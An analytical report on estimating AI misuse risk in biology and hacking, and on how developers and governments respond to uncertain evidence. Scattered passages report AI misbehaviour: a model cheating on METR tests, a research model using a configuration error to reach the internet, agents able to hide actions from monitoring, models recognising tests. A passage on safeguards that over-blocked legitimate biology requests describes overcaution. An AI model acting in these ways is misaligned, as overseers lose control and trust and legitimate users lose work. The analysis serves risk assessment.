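The 0.1% and 0.6% match the median estimates in the full report from eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters). The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Implied deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15%, then 1.05% | 2,000, then 14,000 | 1.3 million in both cases |
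| All eleven reviewers | 0.1%, then 0.6% | 2,000, then 8,000 | 2 million, then 1.3 million |
| The six experts | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 5,000, then 7,000 | 2.5 million, then 1.2 million |

On these figures, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's estimate and only 2,000 in the experts'. The experts probably didn't believe that AI would make epidemics half as deadly, although their row seems to imply it. The median chance and the median number of deaths can come from different people, so the result of dividing one by the other may not match anyone's view.

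Some reviewers also disagreed so much that their 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. The experts' median estimate of the number of people able to make a virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Because everyone had seen the draft, the similar totals are weaker confirmation than eleven independent estimates would be.

In Righetti's own row, the implied toll is 1.3 million deaths, but the report puts D at 2.5 million. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, raised by rare and very deadly epidemics, while the 14,000 is the median of the simulated results. An expected value should also be an average. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies an average of nearly 60,000, about four times the 14,000 reported.

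The range for the yearly chance is also wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without further AI progress and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. The ratio between the two estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate, because some errors affect both equally. For example, if Righetti has overestimated everyone's willingness tenfold, both estimates are ten times too high, but the second is still seven times the first. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't imply that further AI progress might add no risk.

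### A worm that needs one rare skill

The second GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), covers programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine and encrypt or destroy data. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle is what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker deep control of the machine.

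Events in 2017 support this. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms, which suggests that many people would do so again if they had the skill.

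Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by skill. For each class i, they multiply the probability that it is capable of launching such a worm by the probability that at least one member would be willing, which gives pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

If only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 40% and 30%, the total would be 58%, not 70%, because in some years both would attack. The formula treats the classes as independent, although a single patch could stop them all.

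The AI scenario again assumes a test result, this time that a study finds frontier models enable 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the model and that the model has no safeguards. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters answered each wave of the survey. The table gives their median estimates for 2026. The first row is calculated from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

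| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI spreads the skill | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI spreads the skill | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The forecast chance of a very damaging worm roughly triples in both groups, and expected damage rises 4.5-fold in one and 3.3-fold in the other. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to have caused about $10 billion in damage, which suggests a rate of about 6% a year, close to the superforecasters' baseline of 5%. But major worms caused only around $1 billion in damage a year on average over that period. Halstead and Righetti call the groups' baselines for expected annual damage, $10 billion and $15 billion, implausible and put more weight on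 their other methods.

Part of the problem is that few people can tell tiny probabilities apart, such as 0.095% and 0.01%. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That answer alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage, possibly more than worms have caused in a typical year. An answer of 0.01% would add only about a tenth as much.

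When Halstead and Righetti instead combined the respondents' estimated chance of a $10 billion worm with a plausible range of damage, they got a baseline of $2.4 billion for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Two questions in the same survey therefore produced baselines that differ by a factor of six to ten, although the predicted increase was threefold to fivefold in both cases. As in the biology report, the respondents' answers are a better guide to how much AI would multiply the risk than to how large the risk is.

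### From benchmark scores to damage

Both GovAI reports start from dramatic test results that are imagined. The safety organisation SaferAI tries to work with any score on an existing test. Its *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
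3. Estimate all of these with little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that should predict how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each number would change at a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each number, read one another's reasoning, and can then revise their answers. The result is a statement such as "above this score, expected damage probably exceeds $1 billion a year", which a company or regulator can compare with a limit set in advance.

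The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to cyberattacks, running the simulation for each expert with estimates conditioned on benchmark scores. Analysts can then update the estimate when a new model is scored, without interviewing the experts again. But the estimate also has the benchmark's weaknesses, and it stops being informative once every new model solves nearly all the puzzles.

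Few people know both AI and hacking well enough to answer such questions, so SaferAI has also explored using language models as estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts. Using a model costs little, but one that has learned from the experts' published work may repeat their mistakes, so its agreement with them shouldn't count as independent support.

SaferAI takes much of its approach from older industries. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure by testing parts thousands of times, but there is no equivalent way to measure how many people would release a worm.

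### Slow and rapid worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants answered questions directly about outcomes, skipping the intermediate factors. They imagined two versions of 2030, a slow one in which AI is still a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

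| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people, hundreds of times the toll in Righetti's model, so these probabilities are not comparable with that model's. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 12.5 times as high in the rapid world, and the chances by later dates are five times as high. Cybercrime losses in 2031 are 52% higher in that world.

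These forecasts compare two imagined worlds that may differ in laws, investment and relations between states as well as in AI progress. Some of those differences could cause rapid progress, and some could follow from it. The forecasts therefore don't measure an effect the way a randomised trial does, where the groups differ only by chance and in whether they have a model. For example, experts expected cybercrime losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. What AI can do in 2030 cannot cause thefts in 2026, but rapid progress by 2030 would partly be a sign that AI was already stronger or more widely used in 2026.

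A capability test could still change an overall estimate by changing how likely the rapid world seems. Suppose, for simplicity, that only these two worlds are possible and someone accepts the medians for 2030. If they think rapid progress 20% likely, their overall estimate is

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.08% ≈ 0.26%

If a surprising test result moved the 20% up to 30%, the total would rise to about 0.36%. The 1% and the 0.08% come from the panel's forecasts, but those forecasts don't show how far any particular result should move the 20%.

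### Is the precision false?

The main objection to all these models is that they multiply guesses and present the product as knowledge. The arithmetic of uncertainty gives this some force. If the plausible range of each of k factors spans a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the range of the product spans a factor of

10^√k

The range is 100 with four factors and about 280 with six. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the same experts are too pessimistic about every factor, the range for four factors is 10,000. Halstead and Righetti warn that adding factors makes such correlated errors more likely, and that readers tend to give numbers too much weight.

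A single average can also hide a disagreement about facts. Forecasters in Righetti's wider survey were split on whether any virus design now known could start an epidemic, and Righetti puts the chance that one could at about 40%. The risk from known designs is about two and a half times the published average of 0.15% if one could, and close to zero if none could.

The objection about adaptation is more serious, because simply multiplying the factors leaves out how people would change their behavior. Attackers may try more often if they are more likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the graduates' laboratory success alone rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness alone rises to one per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise. Righetti includes some of this effect by doubling the willingness of graduates and the general public, but the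 factor of two is a guess.

Defenders also adapt, so extrapolating an attack's early growth can overstate its harm. The WannaCry worm was doubling about every 1.2 hours until a researcher triggered a hidden off switch. Halstead and Righetti calculate that 13 more hours at that rate would have caused $3.9 trillion of damage. They reject that figure because companies would have disconnected their machines and the worm would have run out of easy targets. They instead use $150 billion as a rough upper limit.

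Timing matters too. Halstead and Righetti expect new exploit-finding models to increase the danger mainly in the first weeks and months, before users install patches. If the rate of attacks tripled for three months and then returned to normal, the total for the year would be only 1.5 times the usual one:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

Their formula leaves out any benefit to defenders. The survey respondents, who answered directly about 2026, may have allowed for it, and several mentioned a temporary window of danger. Asking directly about the outcome has this advantage, but it makes it harder to see why people disagree. Using both methods, as Halstead and Righetti did, at least shows when the two conflict.

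Defenders of quantification reply that people who leave out the numbers are usually making the same guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong, for example if yearly losses stay flat, than a forecast of a "significant" rise. Stating each factor also lets readers find the assumptions that matter. Readers can see from Righetti's table that the laboratory result alone would triple the risk, and they can reject the assumptions behind the rest of the increase.

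The worm survey's forecasts gave specific years, so they can be checked against later evidence. The median expert expected AI to spread the skill of writing elite exploits in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. These were the developer's own tests, not a study of moderately skilled hackers. But Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecast dates conservative, and can't rule out that an openly available model of that strength would meet their condition.

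This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which cause harm often enough to test a forecast, and for individual factors that researchers can measure, such as whether 1% or 11% of graduates can make a virus in a laboratory trial. It is weaker for the total risk of an engineered epidemic, which is too rare for a decade of data to test. It is weakest for willingness. A reader who doubts Righetti's figure of 0.3 per million biologists can substitute another and see how the total changes, but capability tests cannot determine which figure is right.

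## How much should a single finding count?

A single test seldom settles any factor in a risk model, though the model can show how much the total risk would change if one did. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study of non-experts who tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 10% succeed without a model, about 34% succeed with one. Yet the Active Site trial found no significant benefit when novices had to do laboratory work. Someone who thinks most attackers would fail in the laboratory should give the trial more weight than the protocol study.

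How far a finding should move an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which in turn depends on details of the test.

| A result counts for more if | Example |
|---|---|
| The tested step stops most attackers | A high success rate in the laboratory would matter more than a perfect score on planning. |
| The task resembles the real one | ProtocolQA does poorly here, because an attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure. |
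| Other people did the task without the model | The students who planned an attack with AI in 2023 had no comparison group, so the exercise could not measure uplift. |
| The model cannot have memorised the answers | Anthropic gave models only the pseudonyms of Twitter users, and no model could locate them. |
| Few people expected it | o3 matched a top team of virologists at least five years before the median forecast. |

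### Ruling out and ruling in

A model cannot be more likely to complete a whole attack than to complete any one step that the attack requires. A model that fails an easy required step therefore probably can't complete the attack. Passing only removes a reason for reassurance, because the model may still fail the other steps. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to biology benchmarks (sets of questions that a computer can mark). It treats a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls a high score "highly ambiguous".

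Suppose that an easy test is passed by 98% of models that give large uplift and 60% of models that don't. If a researcher initially puts the probability that a model gives large uplift at 20%, a pass raises it to only 29%, but a failure cuts it to about 1%.

David Krueger argues that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is true of hard, realistic tests, because even a dangerous model may fail them. But almost every dangerous model passes an easy test, so failing one is evidence that a model is not dangerous.

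NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary US guidance, recommends using both kinds, starting with cheap tests that could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability and moving on to costlier, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. With the invented figures above, the cheap test would clear 324 of 1,000 models, including four that give large uplift, and leave 676 for closer study. NIST warns that the closer study may not confirm the initial concern.

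Failure on a harmless stand-in task is reassuring only if the task is at least as easy as the real one, as NIST recommends for red teams. If it is harder, the team might fail at something an attacker would never need to do. Testers should also allow for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, for example, used basic scaffolds, and an attacker might build better ones.

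Tasks that are easy for people may be hard for a model. Leading systems still make mistakes when they count the objects in an image, yet they write working software. A failure at counting is therefore almost no evidence about a model's ability to hack. A model's failure at a step also matters little if the attacker can do that step without it. A trained biologist, for example, doesn't need a model to recognise unhealthy cells.

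### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that two of the three most common public tests of biological risk were largely saturated, and that the Virology Capabilities Test was the exception. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most such benchmarks.

Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones now pass a test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, so a pass would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 20.7%. A failure would still be informative in theory, but only about 4% of models would fail, and many of those failures might come from refusals or a broken set-up.

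The first passing scores on a test still count as evidence after the test becomes saturated. A researcher who raised a risk estimate because of them should keep it there, but shouldn't raise it again for each later model that gets the same score. Saturation affects a large share of the published evidence, because benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documents that Epoch AI examined.

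Uplift trials can also have a ceiling. Anthropic's threshold for serious concern in its trial of Claude Opus 4 included a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Five times that score is 125%, so if the scale stopped at 100%, even a model that gave everybody a perfect plan would have stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold could be reached.

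### Why negative results expire

A negative result means that one group of testers, with certain tools and limited time, did not get a certain model to do something. Somebody with better tools may later succeed with the same model. For example, changing only the scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's successful network attacks from 3 to 37. Old results also become a poor guide to what AI in general can do as new models come out, even if those results remain correct for the models tested.

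In early 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, some of whom could use GPT-4. The uplift ratio was 1.15, which was not statistically significant. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cited this trial in December 2024 in arguing that current language models posed no immediate biological risk. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. Anthropic's assessment also changed. Its 2024 model, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached even the company's most cautious thresholds for biology, but in May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, mainly because of Claude Opus 4's abilities in biology.

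*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also covered specialised biological design tools, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language, and found them too unreliable to pose much risk. In 2026, researchers reported using such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. As CSIS notes, this took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is not evidence that a novice could do it. But it does weaken the argument that design tools are too unreliable to pose much risk.

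If an ability improves at a steady rate, it is possible to estimate how long a negative result will last:

months until the result expires = d × log₂(gap)

Here d is the doubling time in months, and the gap is the length of the dangerous task divided by the length of the tasks a model can now do. If the dangerous task is eight times as long, the gap closes after three doublings. For hacking, three doublings take about 14 months at AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, or 24 months at its earlier estimate of 8. Laboratory skill has no comparable trend, so the formula can't estimate when the gap in the Active Site result would close.

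A positive result lasts longer than a negative one, because once a model has finished a 32-step attack, later failures can't show that it lacked the ability. The exception is when the test was flawed, for example because the model had seen the questions in training or cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Even a valid positive result can become less relevant to risk, because an attack that works on today's software may be useless once everyone has installed a patch.

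### Counting the same evidence twice

When a model passes several tests, multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are independent. This means that, among models equally dangerous in the relevant sense, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass another.

The test in the worked example had a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, so one pass would raise a 20% estimate to 40%. Three independent passes would raise it to about 83%. If the three tests measured exactly the same skill, a model that passed one would pass them all, and the estimate should stay at 40%.

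Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose that, among models that passed the first test, 95% of those that give large uplift also pass the second, and so do 80% of those that don't. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19 and raises the estimate from 40% to 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. Five biology benchmarks that all improve when a developer releases a generally better model may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

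Reassuring results can overlap too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* covers four early uplift studies that found little or no effect, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of them. Any weakness in how Gryphon designed tasks or scored plans could have affected all three, though this doesn't mean that the results were wrong. The consultancy Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's trial of attack planning.

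Evidence from different methods is less likely to share a flaw. The evidence that models can break into networks comes from AISI's ranges, Irregular's separate set of challenges, and accidental breaches of real organisations by Anthropic's models. These sources have different weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence than three similar puzzle scores would be.

### Doubts about the tester and the test

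A developer that tests its own model has reasons to find it safe, since a worrying result can delay a release or require costly safeguards. It may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because that can make the model seem more powerful. Epoch AI suggests giving more weight to outside testers such as AISI, SecureBio and RAND, although they test less often and may not get the newest models before release. Outsiders can at least criticise the results that developers publish, but when Epoch AI looked at eight companies in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they tested for biological risk.

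Small samples are a problem whoever does the testing. The trials that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed include two by Anthropic with only eight and ten people per group. Suppose that 10% of people can do a task without a model and 50% can do it with one, which is a fivefold uplift. A trial with ten people per group, graded pass or fail, would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance, which would require around 35 people per group. Trials that grade each plan on a scale can have a better chance of finding a difference with the same number of people.

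Results from trials like these can also vary for the same model. The review lists a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for the next generation gives the same model a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, on what seems to be the same kind of task. A reader who saw only one of the cards could get the wrong impression.

Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating "no significant difference" as a sign of safety. They want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, and then show that the true effect is probably smaller. The Active Site trial's estimate for the three core tasks ranged from 0.69 to 2.35 times the success rate without models. That range is reassuring to someone worried about a fivefold uplift, but it includes the possibility of a doubling.

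For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues are wary of strict corrections for multiple comparisons, which reduce false alarms but can hide real dangers. They recommend reporting results with and without the correction. On that view, the trial's near-significant result for cell culture deserves attention as a possible warning, though it is weak evidence.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring score may not show how a model would behave in real use.

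### Proof of marginal risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It says researchers should state how a model is supposed to lead to harm, compare the model with existing tools, and study the whole chain from an idea to a release. Its contributors include academics and staff of the model developers Cohere and Mistral AI. They limited their conclusion to the models of the time and wrote that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible".

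The US guidance is similar. NIST recommends that developers specify the attacker, the tasks that lead to harm, how the model helps with each task, and what harm would result, then estimate the marginal risk. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft emphasizes marginal risk more than the first did.

CSIS turns the idea into six things that an evaluation should measure:

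1. The harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. The attacker, and the skills and resources they already have
3. The obstacle that the model removes or weakens
4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
5. The human work and physical obstacles that remain
6. Whether the same ability also helps defenders

The protocol-writing study does well on the second, third and fourth points. It tested non-experts, compared them with people who had internet access, and found a large gain in writing a protocol, by a factor of 4.7. But materials, DNA synthesis and practical technique all remain obstacles, and a headline that reported only the gain would omit them.

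This approach guards against treating every impressive score as a danger, but testers cannot always provide the evidence it requires. NIST acknowledges that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical. The methods are also immature. In a 2026 request for comments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Testers can also specify the wrong threat. The misuse guidance leaves out accidents, so a developer that followed it fully might never have considered agents breaking into another company to learn how a test was scored.

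### Measuring people

Vaccaro and colleagues agree that marginal risk is what matters, but think that only experiments with people can measure it properly. The difference between biology exams and laboratory results supports this view. But these experiments take months, and developers may release several models in that time.

To keep up, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula such as

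U ≈ β₁ × B₁ + β₂ × B₂ + … + βₙ × Bₙ

Each B is a score on one benchmark, and researchers would estimate each β from earlier trials with people. They would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the formula predicted worrying uplift. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the review contains only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks, which is far too few to fit a formula with many benchmarks. A saturated benchmark would also stop contributing to the prediction just as models became more capable.

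### Acting before the proof arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may impose rules that are ineffective or even harmful. But evidence about risk arrives more slowly than new capabilities do, so waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A simple rule from decision theory shows what a demand for proof implies. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real danger costs M. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting is the better choice when

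p > F / (F + M)

Someone who refuses to act until they are 95% sure of a danger treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. If missing the danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, they should act whenever its probability is above 5%. For a possible epidemic, the second ratio seems closer to the truth, at least for easy precautions such as extra monitoring.

The rule doesn't justify every precaution. Anyone can make p look large enough by imagining a terrible enough outcome, so the probability still has to come from evidence. F can also be large, because safeguards that block dangerous requests sometimes block defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers.

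It is right to demand careful evidence of marginal risk when deciding how far to change an estimate, but too strict to demand it before every precaution. In 2025, for example, Epoch AI concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests made such help plausible and could not rule it out.

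## When do developers and governments act on unsettled evidence?

In an early case, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 against a danger it had not established. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to models, paused training and shelved a release on inconclusive evidence. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but the government published almost nothing about its reasons.

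### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, called High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

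A threshold also needs a default for unclear cases. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required stricter safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Tests often can't show that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a developer considers a threshold ruled out only when the probability of having crossed it is below 5%. In the first section's worked example, a negative result left a 6.7% probability of large uplift, so the developer would have to add safeguards whatever the test found. Better elicitation cut that probability to 1.8%, low enough to release the model without them. So when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, the reason may be weak tests, a strong model, or both.

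A developer could also use the phrase truthfully whether it thinks the danger is 6% likely or 90% likely. Outsiders can't narrow that range when the developer doesn't publish the scores that would put a model over the threshold, as METR complained about OpenAI.

### Precautions in biology

Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need its stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, but it was unsure about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the worry was that a novice terrorist could use the model to make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" because it could not rule this out.

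The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of requests about weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are very large files, so this limit makes them harder to steal. Anthropic (2026) later described the burden of ASL-3 as reasonable. The company could have removed the safeguards if further tests had been reassuring.

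Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not done so publicly. Without a public definition, outsiders could hardly check whether Opus 4 fell short of that level.

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software tools, as High in biology. This too was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. OpenAI was less cautious about o3, which it rated below High. That rating helped justify publishing the gpt-oss weights in August. Anyone who accepted the second section's estimate of a 35% chance that o3 would in hindsight count as High could not have ruled High out. Caution also mattered more for gpt-oss,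 because OpenAI can restrict ChatGPT agent at any time but cannot recall published weights.

By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. The finding on known weapons probably changed little in practice. Anthropic had already committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections on models past these thresholds, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. The finding on novel weapons is harder to interpret because Anthropic had updated that threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so Opus 5.5 and the earlier Mythos 5 fell below slightly different thresholds.

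A threshold also gives no protection if a developer fails to switch on the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month period when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

Developers sometimes loosen safeguards as well. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Too many of the blocked requests had been legitimate. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could have made this change without thinking the model less dangerous. If the removed blocks had stopped almost no misuse, removing them helped biologists and added almost no risk.

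### From High to Critical in hacking

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it had more direct evidence, including 181 working exploits for Firefox that the model had produced. It thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

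Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had planned a wide release for February but took four more months to build protections, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). By June, Anthropic had changed its decision because of the new safeguards, although its models were at least as good at hacking as before.

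Anthropic held back its strongest model over the danger of hacking, although no formal threshold for hacking required it to. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February, and that hacking had never been a full category there. A developer can therefore act on a finding even without a threshold.

OpenAI did have a formal category for hacking risk. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models would probably reach the High level, according to Axios's *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at that level for hacking, again as a precaution.

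On 7 August, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security around the model before it had finished testing. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

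OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are. The early warning now looks justified. OpenAI moved from doubt to a firm rating within 25 days, and the model later broke into AISI's hardened network, though nobody was defending the network.

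### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's pauses had more to do with its models' behaviour than with their test scores. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face intrusion as well as the early evidence about Astra. By then, the company had paused part of its training for two weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its training environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses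 in a review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

In November, OpenAI published its safeguards for each stage from training to public release. It said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

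OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A capability threshold alone could not have prompted this decision, because the problem was how the model tended to behave. No rate of unauthorised behaviour has been published for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to say whether it behaved worse than earlier models, or by how much.

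On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its next generation of models for at least six weeks. This delay, the company's most recent, did not follow a finding. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, while KTVU says Anthropic delayed training. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* is the most specific, reporting that the company moved the start of pre-training, usually the first stage of making a model, from November to January.

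Amodei called the six-week delay precautionary and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect its model weights better and raise its standards for how models behave, and may extend the delay if progress is too slow. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. He published no test result that would let outsiders judge whether the delay is too short or unnecessary.

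### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, a government order under export-control law barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

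*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the controls on these two models the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

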